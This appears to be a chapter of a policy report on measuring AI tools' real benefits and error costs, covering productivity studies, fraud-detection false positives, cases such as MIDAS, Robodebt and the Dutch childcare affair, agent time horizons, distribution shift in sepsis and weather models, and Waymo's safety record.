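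That slowdown finding is now out of date. METR's follow-up, *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), covered newer tools and estimated that developers from the original trial took 18 per cent less time with AI. For newly recruited developers the reduction was 4 per cent. The uncertainty ranges for both estimates include a small slowdown. Both estimates are also probably too low, because many developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, so the experiment missed some of the work on which AI helped most. The original trial is still useful because it showed that experienced developers misjudged their own time savings by 39 percentage points, which is a good reason not to base a business case on a staff survey.

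Even when people work faster, their results may grow less than their activity. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose research MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise correspondingly. If both figures applied to the same developers, each release would now involve more than twice as much coding activity as before. One plausible explanation is that people still have to decide what to build, review the code and test it, and these steps limit how much a team can release.

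A 30 per cent increase in releases is still a substantial gain. Downloads measure its value imperfectly, since users have limited time for new software and a better version of an old program may not attract more users. But a company that projected its benefit from coding activity would have expected an increase in releases six times as large as the one it got.

Other well-designed studies have found gains. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three experiments covering 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Developers randomly assigned an AI assistant completed about 26 per cent more tasks, though with a wide margin of error. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents whose employer introduced an assistant in stages, and compared agents who had it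 with those still waiting. With the assistant, agents resolved 15 per cent more problems per hour on average. Less experienced agents improved in both speed and quality, while the most experienced gained little speed and their quality fell slightly. An increase in resolved problems is stronger evidence of a benefit than an increase in code changes, because a resolved problem is close to what the customer wanted.

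For transcription, the closest comparison comes from medicine. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors to one of two transcription tools or to neither. One tool reduced the time doctors spent writing notes by about 10 per cent compared with doctors who had neither, and the other made no clear difference. Doctors' notes differ from probation records, so officers may well save more. Still, the results of this trial, which had a comparison group, are far below the 50 and 75 per cent reported from the probation pilots.

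*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Users of AI chatbots reported saving about 3 per cent of their working time on average, but the study found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours. The data cover only the first two years after ChatGPT's release, and gains can take longer to reach pay. Gains can also go to employers or customers, so the finding does not prove that nobody benefited.

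### How few governments measure the result

Governments seldom collect evidence of this kind. The OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026) found that 35 of 36 member countries use AI in at least one area of government, but only 10 report measuring the financial or non-financial impact of any use. Yet half say they use evidence of potential savings when deciding whether to adopt AI. Many countries appear to rely on forecasts without checking whether they come true. The survey answers cover 2023 and 2024, and Germany and the United States did not take part.

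Some of the successes the OECD describes also need closer reading. A Korean system that helps officials write requests for proposals cut preparation time by 70 per cent, but only for that one task. In Iceland, a chatbot handles 90 per cent of citizens' correspondence, but that figure does not measure how many people got a correct answer. Brazil's Alice system looks for fraud and waste in public purchasing. In 2023 it analysed nearly 191,000 purchases and prompted 203 audits of contracts worth the equivalent of €4.15 billion. The audits could have saved only a small fraction of that amount. Alice also helped cut the time for processing an audit from 400 days to 8, which may well have prevented losses. To estimate Alice's financial benefit, an assessor would need to know how much in losses the auditors recovered or prevented, and how much they would have found without the system.

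The OECD concludes that difficulty in measuring impact contributes to a proliferation of pilots with little potential to scale. But a government that never measures a pilot's impact may also expand it because it is popular.

### From time saved to national productivity

Estimates for whole economies add up savings on millions of tasks. Acemoglu (2024), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, calculated that AI would raise total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital) in the United States by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years. Tamkin and McCrory (2025), in *Estimating AI Productivity Gains from Claude Conversations*, published by Anthropic, were more optimistic. They estimated that current AI models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth. By their calculation, that corresponds to about 1.1 points a year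 of total factor productivity, or roughly 11 per cent over a decade, which is more than 16 times Acemoglu's figure.

The two studies use much the same formula:

Productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu begins with research suggesting that AI could affect about 20 per cent of tasks. He assumes that employers will find it profitable to use AI for 23 per cent of these within ten years, which leaves 4.6 per cent of all tasks. He averages the results of two experiments to estimate that AI saves 27 per cent of labour costs on these tasks. Since labour makes up a little over half the cost of the tasks, this reduces their total cost by about 14.4 per cent. Multiplying 4.6 per cent by 14.4 per cent gives 0.66 per cent.

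Tamkin and McCrory make more favourable assumptions about both parts. They had Claude examine 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each task would take a person with and without its help. The estimated time saving averaged about 80 per cent. They then assumed that within ten years the whole economy would use AI for the kinds of task they had observed.

If employers used AI for all the tasks it could affect, Acemoglu's total would rise from 0.66 to about 2.9 per cent. If the saving on labour also rose from 27 to 80 per cent, the total would reach about 8.5 per cent. These two assumptions, how widely employers adopt AI and how much labour it saves, account for most of the gap between the studies. The rest comes from differences in which tasks each study counts and how it weights them.

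Acemoglu's estimate now looks too low, because its inputs come from systems available by 2023 and AI can now do much longer and harder tasks. But the Anthropic estimate has problems at every step. Claude estimated its own time savings, and people probably use it for tasks where they expect it to help. The estimate also leaves out the time they spend checking and correcting its answers after the conversation ends. When Anthropic later allowed for tasks that Claude fails to complete, the projected gain fell by at least a third. Anthropic also sells Claude, which is a reason to examine the assumptions closely but not to reject them.

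Both studies assume that the resources AI saves go into producing something else of value. If half the saved time produced nothing, as in the probation example, each estimate would fall by about half. Neither estimate includes AI that speeds up research, which could make the gains much larger, or the possibility of catastrophe, which some growth models discussed later include. A finance ministry should therefore treat a national forecast as a set of assumptions to vary. Such a forecast is a poor basis for judging a single purchase, since a tool can fail in one office while AI raises productivity across the country.

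### What a usable benefit claim needs

A usable claim contains enough information for someone else to check whether it was true. It needs a baseline, measured before anyone uses the tool. For Justice Transcribe, that means how many minutes officers spent on notes for each type of meeting and how often those notes contained mistakes. Without the error rate, the ministry cannot tell whether the tool has made the records better or worse.

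It also needs a comparison group, because other things change at the same time. If the probation service simplified its forms in the same month, a before-and-after comparison would credit the tool with the time saved by the simpler forms. The easiest remedy is to introduce a tool in stages and choose at random which offices get it first. It is largely too late to do this for probation officers, who all now have Justice Transcribe. But the ministry is piloting a similar tool for reports to courts and considering others for prisons and the police, so it could still test those fairly.

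The full cost includes the licence, staff training, managers' time spent on complaints, and the work of checking the output and correcting old records when a fault is found. If officers need an extra five minutes to correct one note in ten, that adds an average of half a minute per meeting, or 22,500 hours a year across 2.7 million meetings.

Finally, the claim needs a date on which a named person will compare the forecast with the result, and a decision about what will happen if the result falls short. Instead of "450,000 hours a year", the ministry could give a less impressive figure that an auditor could test. It could promise that by a certain month, officers with the tool will spend at least six fewer minutes per meeting writing and checking notes than similar staff without it, and will make serious errors no more often. It could also commit to renewing the contract only if the tool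 meets that standard.

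## Counting errors and putting a price on them

When a supplier calls a tool "95 per cent accurate", that one number combines two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a case the tool wrongly flags, and a missed case is one it should have flagged but did not. In fraud detection, a false positive harms an honest claimant, while a missed case costs the agency money. An assessor needs to count the two separately and put a price on each.

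In this example, whose figures are all invented, an agency uses a tool to flag fraudulent benefit claims. The agency handles 1,000,000 claims a year, of which 10,000 (1 per cent) are fraudulent. The tool catches 90 per cent of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the honest ones.

### Why most of the flags are wrong

The tool correctly flags 9,000 fraudulent claims. It also flags 5 per cent of the 990,000 honest claims, which is 49,500. So only 15 per cent of the 58,500 flagged claims are fraudulent. Most are honest because honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, so even 5 per cent of the honest claims is a large number. The tool is still informative, since a flagged claim is 15 times as likely to be fraudulent as a claim picked at random.

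The base rate is the proportion of cases in which the target is present. If 10 per cent of claims were fraudulent, the same tool would produce 90,000 correct flags and 45,000 false ones, so two in three flags would be right. A supplier who tested it on a sample in which half the claims were fraudulent would find that 95 per cent of its flags were right. The supplier could report that result honestly, but the agency could learn almost nothing from it about the agency's own claims.

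Overall accuracy is no better a guide. The tool classifies 949,500 of the million claims correctly, or 95 per cent. A program that never flagged anybody would classify 99 per cent correctly but catch no fraud.

Real systems produce false alarms on this scale. Fortune (2024) reported Amnesty International's finding that 90 per cent of the cases Danish officials opened because of one algorithm were not fraud. The algorithm is used to find people who have moved abroad while still receiving benefits. Amnesty's main objection was that it uses nationality. The 90 per cent figure alone does not show that the algorithm is useless, because this kind of fraud is rare and a quick look at a file may do little harm. The false alarms would be much more serious if officials stopped people's payments while they looked.

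### The first-year sum

Suppose the agency recovers an average of £2,000 from each fraudulent claim it catches, so the benefit in the business case is £18 million. Staff review every flag, at £50 each, and clear 80 per cent of the false ones. The agency still accuses 9,900 honest people, at an average cost to each of £1,000 in lost payments, time and distress. The baseline is an agency that makes no fraud checks.

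| First year | £ million |
|---|---|
| Recovery on 9,000 fraudulent claims | 18.000 |
| Review of 58,500 flags | −2.925 |
| 9,900 wrongful accusations | −9.900 |
| **Net gain** | **5.175** |

On these figures, the tool is worth having, but the gain is 29 per cent of the amount claimed. The agency's accounts would show a larger gain of £15.075 million. That figure is correct for the agency's budget, but it overstates the policy's benefit because it leaves out the cost of wrongful accusations, which claimants bear. The calculation does not count the 1,000 fraudulent claims that the tool misses as a cost, because the agency would not have caught them without the tool either.

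Many tools score each case and let the buyer choose the minimum score that triggers a flag. Suppose a stricter setting catches 60 per cent of the fraud but wrongly flags only 1 per cent of honest claims. Recovery falls to £12 million, review costs fall to £0.795 million, and the agency wrongly accuses 1,980 people instead of 9,900. The net gain rises by 78 per cent, to £9.225 million, even though the tool catches a third less fraud. A supplier whose fee depended on the money recovered would have no reason to point this out. The agency in the example has not tried the stricter setting.

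### The people whom the tool replaces

Few agencies start with no fraud checks. Suppose this one already had investigators who reviewed 20,000 claims a year at £50 each, caught 3,000 frauds and wrongly accused 1,000 people. Their work would be worth £4 million a year after subtracting the costs of review and wrongful accusations. Replacing them with the tool would gain £1.175 million, not £5.175 million, and would add 8,900 wrongful accusations. If the investigators had instead wrongly accused 5,000 people, their work would have been worth nothing, and replacing them would gain the full £5.175 million.

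The comparison has to cover the number of mistakes as well as the rate. A computer with the same error rate as a person can still harm far more people because it handles more cases. Law professor Rachael Kohl notes in *Automated Stategraft* that Michigan's automated system decided more fraud cases in two years than the state's unemployment agency had processed in either of the two preceding decades.

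### Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands

Michigan's system, MIDAS, issued fraud decisions automatically from October 2013 to August 2015. It used rules written by people, not AI that learned from data. A federal appeals court explained in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute* that the agency wanted to automate as much of the claims process as possible and programmed "logic trees" to identify fraud. If a claimant did not return a questionnaire, the system recorded a finding of fraud. Kohl, who used to represent claimants, writes that the agency sent many decisions to out-of-date addresses, and that a decision became final unless appealed within 30 days.

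MIDAS also averaged people's income over every week of a three-month quarter, as the trial court described in *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*. Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in the first half of a quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits. The formula would record her as earning $500 in each of the 13 weeks, so she would appear to have hidden earnings in weeks when she had none.

The best-known figure about MIDAS, that it was wrong 93 per cent of the time, comes from Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), which covered an early check of only some of the cases. The full results appear in the Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Officials reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed and reversed about 44,100, or 70 per cent. In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but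 had not intended fraud. The distinction matters because a fraud finding carried a penalty of 400 per cent. One of Kohl's clients, a disabled veteran, had collected $8,946 in benefits and faced $43,846 in penalties.

Australia's Robodebt scheme also relied on income averaging, with no machine learning. *Accountability and justice*, which argued for a public inquiry, estimated that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people and pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. The head of the later Royal Commission called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable" method, in a preface reproduced in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary from Australia's financial regulator, the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government continued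 it until November 2019. The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* records that the government settled a class action the following year and reduced all debts that depended on averaging to zero.

Only the Dutch childcare benefits affair involved machine learning. In 2013 the tax authority introduced a risk model with a self-learning algorithm to find applications that were likely to be wrong or fraudulent (Amnesty International, 2021). When the model selected a parent, officials stopped the benefit and opened an investigation.

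The model cannot be the only cause of the affair, because the wrongful demands began nine years before it did. DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), on a parliamentary inquiry, dates the demands from 2004 to 2019. Officials required parents to repay every penny they had ever received, sometimes because of the smallest mistake. A more accurate model would have selected fewer honest parents, but those it selected would still have faced the same rules.

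| | Michigan | Australia | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Hand-written rules and income averaging | Income averaging | Self-learning risk model from 2013, with harsh repayment rules |
| People or cases | About 44,100 fraud findings reversed on review | About 433,000 people | 43,753 recognised victims by the end of 2025 |
| Money | $20.8 million in refunds after the review | A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts | €6.9 billion spent on redress by the end of 2025 |
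| Aim | Automate as many decisions as possible | Recover overpayments | Find wrong or fraudulent applications |
| What the aim left out | Whether an overpaid person meant to deceive | Whether the debts existed | What happened to parents after selection |

Two of the three systems were simple, which is not unusual. Raji and colleagues cite research showing that many public systems described as "intelligent" are simple models built on hand-made rules. Whether a system is simple or advanced, an assessor can count its errors the same way, by taking a random sample of its decisions and establishing the right answer for each.

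An agency can also mistake errors for benefits. Michigan paid penalties and interest from fraud cases into a special fund, which grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public. The legislature then took $10 million from it to help balance the state budget. In the invented example, suppose the agency demanded £2,000 from each of the 9,900 people it wrongly accused, and they all paid. It would report recoveries of £37.8 million instead of £18 million, so the wrongful accusations would more than double the tool's apparent benefit. An assessor should exclude money collected from wrongly accused people and treat unexpectedly high recoveries as a reason to check more cases.

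### What a wrongful accusation costs

Compensation payments could provide a basis for the invented price of £1,000. Michigan agreed in 2022 to pay $20 million to settle a class action. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, puts the number of claimants at about 3,000, which is an average of roughly $6,700 each. But the State of Michigan (2022) said that a court had restricted the lawsuit to people from whom the state first collected money on or after 9 March 2015, so the settlement understates the total harm. The average may also not reflect the typical case, because people who lost no money could not claim.

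The Dutch figures are much higher. According to the government's answers to parliament in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), recognised victims received an average of about €40,400 after a full assessment. That average doesn't measure harm, because about 60 per cent of them received exactly €30,000, a flat minimum that the government pays whatever the loss. Dividing the €6.9 billion by the 43,753 victims gives about €158,000 each, but this doesn't measure harm either, because the total includes the cost of running the scheme and other forms of help.

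Even the number of victims is disputed. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC, based on seven sources closely involved and on internal emails and memos. If the investigation is right, fewer than 24,000 of the recognised parents were victims. The state secretary for finance rejected the claim in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) because the ministry's postal records show only that officials sent a standard letter, not whether or how a parent replied. Repeating the assessments would be the only way to settle the matter, but the state secretary also refused to do that. To measure its error rate later, an agency has to keep the evidence for each decision from the start.

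Some harm has no obvious price. DutchNews reports that social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes. The figure does not show how many of them would have stayed with their parents if the affair had not happened. But even a few such cases would make an average of £1,000 look far too low.

The assessor can calculate the break-even value instead of defending one price. The fraud tool gains £15.075 million before the cost of wrongful accusations, so it breaks even if the 9,900 accusations cost about £1,520 each on average. If the true average is higher, the tool does more harm than good. Officials who object to pricing an injustice can instead decide whether they would wrongly accuse one more person to gain £1,520. A break-even value of £450, as in the probation example, looks low for any mistake that leads to a wrong decision about somebody.

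A few severe cases can reverse the result. Suppose 99 per cent of wrongful accusations cost £1,000 each, but 1 per cent lead to the loss of a home or a business and cost £60,000 each. The average cost rises to £1,590, and the tool makes a net loss of about £670,000. Only 99 of a million claims end this way, so a small pilot would probably miss them. The agency needs to look for these cases, for instance by following up with people who appealed or stopped replying.

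### How much human reviewers catch

The fraud tool is worthwhile only because people check its flags. Without these checks, the agency would wrongly accuse 49,500 people at a cost of £49.5 million and make a net loss of £31.5 million. Review costs £2.925 million and prevents £39.6 million of harm, which makes it by far the best investment in the example.

This makes the result very sensitive to how good the reviewers are:

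| Share of false flags that reviewers clear | Wrongful accusations | Net result, £ million |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4,950 | 10.125 |
| 80% | 9,900 | 5.175 |
| 70% | 14,850 | 0.225 |
| 60% | 19,800 | −4.725 |

Michigan offers some evidence on real reviewers. In the 2017 review, officials reversed 85 per cent of the 40,195 fraud findings that the computer had made alone, and 44 per cent of the other 22,589, which an investigator had also handled. The figures for the invented tool happen to be similar, with 85 per cent of its flags wrong before review and 52 per cent of its accusations wrong after it.

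The Michigan comparison suggests that investigators helped a great deal, but the agency did not choose at random which cases they saw, and those cases may have been stronger to begin with. Investigators also let through about 9,900 findings that the agency later reversed. Having a person involved is therefore an imperfect safeguard.

In the Dutch compensation scheme, the short initial test did not recognise 14,805 parents whom the full assessment later recognised as victims, about a third of all those recognised. If NRC's sources are right, the full assessment accepted people it should have rejected. Either way, the depth of the review changed the decision for thousands of people, so an agency that budgets £50 a case should find out how thorough a review that buys.

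Reviewers can also wrongly clear people who committed fraud, which the example has not yet included. If they wrongly cleared 10 per cent of the correct flags, the agency would lose £1.8 million in recoveries and the net gain would fall to £3.375 million. This could easily happen, because a reviewer who finds that more than five flags in six are false may start clearing them out of habit.

An agency can measure both mistakes before it buys the tool. It can mix cases with known answers into the reviewers' normal work, without telling them which ones, and count how many they get wrong. It should use the time limits and workload assumed in the business case, because error rates measured when reviewers have an hour for each case are a poor guide to error rates when they have ten minutes.

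### Long tasks and compounding errors

An AI agent has many chances to make a mistake in a long job. If it gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and one mistake ruins the job, its chance of completing a job of 100 independent steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. To complete such a job nine times in ten, it would need to get about 99.9 per cent of steps right.

This calculation is too pessimistic when the agent can correct its own mistakes. Software agents, for example, can run their code, see that it fails and repair it. If an agent that is 99 per cent reliable at each step catches and fixes nine in ten of its mistakes, only one step in 1,000 leaves an uncorrected error, and its chance of completing the job rises from 37 to 90 per cent. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by researchers at METR, attributes the growing length of tasks AI can complete mainly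 to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes.

Steps can also fail together. An agent that misunderstands its instructions may carry out every later step perfectly and still produce something useless. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how GPT-5 performed on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt at every task had an independent 50% chance of success, three attempts would complete about seven in eight tasks. With the pattern METR found, no number of attempts would complete more than about two-thirds. An office therefore gains more from learning which jobs the agent can do than from rerunning failed jobs.

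Because of these complications, measuring success on whole tasks is better than multiplying guesses about steps. METR measures an AI agent's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, that the agent completes with a given probability. In May 2026 it put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more for a 50 per cent chance of success, but at only about 3 hours for 80 per cent. It gave only a minimum for the first figure because it regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

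The difference between 16 hours and 3 directly affects the benefit. Suppose an office uses an agent's work without checking it. Each job saves the cost of paying a person to do it, but each failure costs *k* times that amount to fix. Ignoring the price of the agent, the office breaks even when the chance of failure is 1/*k*. If a failure costs twice as much as the job, the agent must succeed half the time, so the office could give it jobs of 16 hours or more. If a failure costs five times as much, it must succeed 80 per cent of the time, and the limit drops to about 3 hours.

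If a failure costs 100 times as much as the job, the agent would need to succeed 99 per cent of the time. METR does not publish a horizon at that level, because measuring it would take many more tasks, all of them very short. METR fits a curve in which the odds of success fall steadily as tasks get longer, and such a curve through the 16-hour and 3-hour horizons would put the 99 per cent horizon at about four minutes. That is a rough extrapolation, and newer models may do much better, but it shows that a 16-hour horizon is a poor guide to performance on work in which mistakes are very expensive.

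METR's tasks are also tidier than most office work. They come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and results that a computer can score. The human times come from skilled people new to the project, and an experienced employee would often be faster. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR scored the work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. A benefits agency should therefore expect shorter horizons on its own work until it has measured them.

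An unreliable agent can still be worthwhile if its work is quick to check. Suppose a 16-hour job costs £800 in staff time, the agent succeeds half the time, and a specialist needs two hours, at a cost of £100, to check whether it has succeeded. The office saves £800 on half the jobs and pays for a check on all of them, so it saves an average of £300 a job. If the check takes eight hours or more, the office saves nothing.

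## Testing performance under unfamiliar conditions

The error counts in the fraud example hold only if next year's claims resemble those used to test the tool. A distribution shift can make a tool useless even if it passed every test, and this tends to happen all at once.

### Three ways conditions can change

New kinds of case may appear. Suppose a fraud tool learned from the claims of people with steady wages, and then couriers paid by the delivery start to claim. Their income varies from week to week, and nothing in the tool's data shows whether that is suspicious.

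The mix of familiar cases may also change. If fraud fell from 1 to 0.5 per cent of claims, the share of flags that were correct would drop from 15 to 8 per cent, even though the tool still processed each claim the same way.

Finally, the relation between signs and outcomes may change. For example, three changes of address in a year may have been a good sign of fraud until rents rose, honest people began moving more often, and people who commit fraud learned to stop reporting their moves. This kind of change is the hardest to notice because the claims themselves look normal, so the agency can discover it only by investigating some of them.

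Developers usually test a system on a random sample of past data that they kept out of training. This sample has the same kinds of cases as the training data, in the same proportions, and the same relationship between inputs and outcomes. If the past data include no recession, the test doesn't measure how the system performs in one.

The failures happen together because one program handles every case. If the fraud tool's mistakes were independent, the number of honest claims it flagged each year would have a standard deviation of about 217, so the total would nearly always fall within about 650 of the expected 49,500. A shift in conditions can change that total by tens of thousands. Human investigators also make mistakes, but one investigator's bad habit affects only her own cases unless a manager orders everyone to adopt it.

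### A recession in the fraud example

Suppose that in one year out of five, a recession brings claims from people who seldom claimed before, such as freelancers who have lost their clients. The tool still catches 9,000 frauds but wrongly flags 15 per cent of honest claims instead of 5 per cent, so false flags rise from 49,500 to 148,500. Reviewers still clear 80 per cent of them, which leaves 29,700 wrongful accusations.

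| £ million | Ordinary year | Recession year |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery on 9,000 fraudulent claims | 18.000 | 18.000 |
| Review of flags | −2.925 | −7.875 |
| Wrongful accusations | −9.900 | −29.700 |
| **Net result** | **5.175** | **−19.575** |

Over four ordinary years and one recession, the tool gains £1.125 million, an average of £0.225 million a year. That makes it barely worth having, and it only breaks even if the chance of a recession rises from the assumed 20 per cent a year to about 21 per cent. If recessions occur one year in four, the tool loses just over £1 million a year. No economist can tell an agency whether the right figure is one in five or one in four.

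The table also makes a generous assumption about how well reviewers would perform in a recession year, when they have to check 157,500 flags instead of 58,500. If they hurry and clear only 70 per cent of the false flags, the recession year costs £34.4 million and the average becomes a loss of £2.7 million. A one-year pilot would probably not reveal these problems, because it would have a four in five chance of falling in an ordinary year.

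### A sepsis alarm in different hospitals

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of developing sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, they reported an area under the curve of 0.63, substantially worse than Epic's own figure. This is the chance that the model scores a random patient who develops sepsis higher than a random patient who does not, so random guessing would score 0.5. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*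 that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and that Epic disputed the study.

Part of the gap came from a difference in what was measured. In IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from the University of Michigan, a researcher says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined the onset of sepsis differently, using billing codes. Still, results varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across external studies, from slightly worse than chance to quite good.

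Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems that had all done so. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92 and beat the old one in all four systems. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, though more than 100 organisations still had the original.

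A hospital would be unwise to rely on those figures without running its own test. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, one site had to set the alarm at a score of 14 and another at 37, so a cut-off copied from elsewhere could be badly wrong. At these settings, between 74 and 87 per cent of flagged patients did not have sepsis. The model did worse at the two sites that were purely specialist referral hospitals, where patients have more complex conditions and sepsis more often begins after admission.

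The researchers also had to leave out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, because the model cannot score them reliably. These patients made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The model caught 60 per cent of the remaining cases there, or about 42 per cent of the total. The study was not designed to establish whether the alarms saved lives.

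### Weather models and storms they have never met

Unlike hospitals, weather researchers can choose which cases a model has never seen. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained copies of an AI model called FourCastNet on weather data from 1979 to 2015. For some copies, they removed every moment with a tropical cyclone of Category 3 or above from the training data. They then tested all the copies on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

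The copies trained without strong storms forecast everyday weather as well as the others, so an average score would not have revealed that they underestimated Category 5 storms. Lower pressure means a stronger storm. Pressure in the real storms fell below 970 hectopascals, but these copies' forecasts barely went under 980, and their training data included no tropical pressure below 988. When the researchers started them from a storm already stronger than any in that data, they predicted that it would weaken. An official using such a forecast would have prepared for a moderate storm, with no warning that the forecast was unreliable.

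In a control, copies that lost the same amount of data at random did fine, so the missing storms, rather than the smaller training set, caused the failure. Copies trained without one ocean's strong storms, but with those from other oceans, still forecast strong storms there with some success.

Newer studies disagree about how far the problem extends. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared three leading AI models with the main European forecast, which a computer calculates from physical equations. Most of the AI models were more accurate on average, but the physics-based forecast was more accurate for record heat, cold and wind. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather exceeded the previous record. The AI models also tended to be wrong about the same events, perhaps because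 they had learned from the same data, so an agency that buys a second AI model as a backup may get less protection than it expects.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, object that this comparison was unfair. Developers had trained those AI models to predict the average of the possible outcomes, which smooths out extremes, whereas the physics forecast was a single possible outcome. Wessel and colleagues instead compared systems that each produce many forecasts. In 2022, 39 to 45 per cent of record temperatures on land were higher than every forecast from the physics system. For the better of two AI systems, the figure was 9 to 17 per cent.

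Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that the best AI model located cyclones more accurately than the physics system for about 90 per cent of the 41 storms they could score in 2025. But it underestimated peak winds, which the physics system estimated more accurately. An emergency planner might reasonably use the AI model to decide where to evacuate and the physics system to decide how strong the shelters must be.

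The newer models are clearly better, but neither October study repeated Sun and colleagues' experiment of withholding strong storms, so neither refutes their findings. Wessel and colleagues also examined only heat, and only in a single year.

### Robotaxis: a large benefit and some odd failures

Robotaxis are a rare case in which people have measured both the benefit and the failures. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes a comparison of its cars with human drivers in the same areas. By June 2026 the cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82 per cent. The rate of crashes causing serious injury or death was 95 per cent lower, or about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

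Waymo has an interest in the result, but it publishes the underlying data, and *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) is a peer-reviewed earlier version of the analysis. The company also acknowledges the analysis's limits. The human figures exclude freeways, none of the cities has much snow, and the comparison does not adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. The human drivers include drunk and tired ones, so the comparison does not show how the cars would do against a sober professional. Waymo adds that the figures are not meant to establish that its cars are "safe enough".

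*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a more independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, supports the same conclusion. It covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. After excluding incidents too minor for a person to report to the police, the institute found 68 per cent fewer crashes than for human drivers, and 81 per cent fewer with injuries. The reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix but only 35 per cent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where there was little data, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher. The institute still depended on Waymo for the mileage. Other companies do not publish theirs, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

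The failures came in unusual conditions. WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) mentions that Waymo drew criticism for how its cars performed during power cuts in San Francisco in December 2025. A power cut is a clear example of a change in conditions that causes many failures at once, because it can put out every traffic light in a district and give every robotaxi there the same problem.

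In April 2026 an empty Waymo car drove into floodwater in San Antonio, and a creek swept it away. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that regulators estimated that all of them had the defect. In June Waymo recalled 3,871 cars after at least 13 had driven onto closed freeways, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026), and it kept the cars off freeways while it worked on a fix.

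In November Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars because some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counts 11 entries into closed lanes and says the company still had no final remedy.

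### What an average safety record shows about rare events

Waymo's average is good evidence about ordinary driving, and the recalls do not change that. By the company's figures, its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Rare failures would have to cause about 841 more injury crashes to offset that benefit, and failures in floods and roadworks have caused far fewer. By contrast, one bad year in five offset almost all of the fraud tool's gains.

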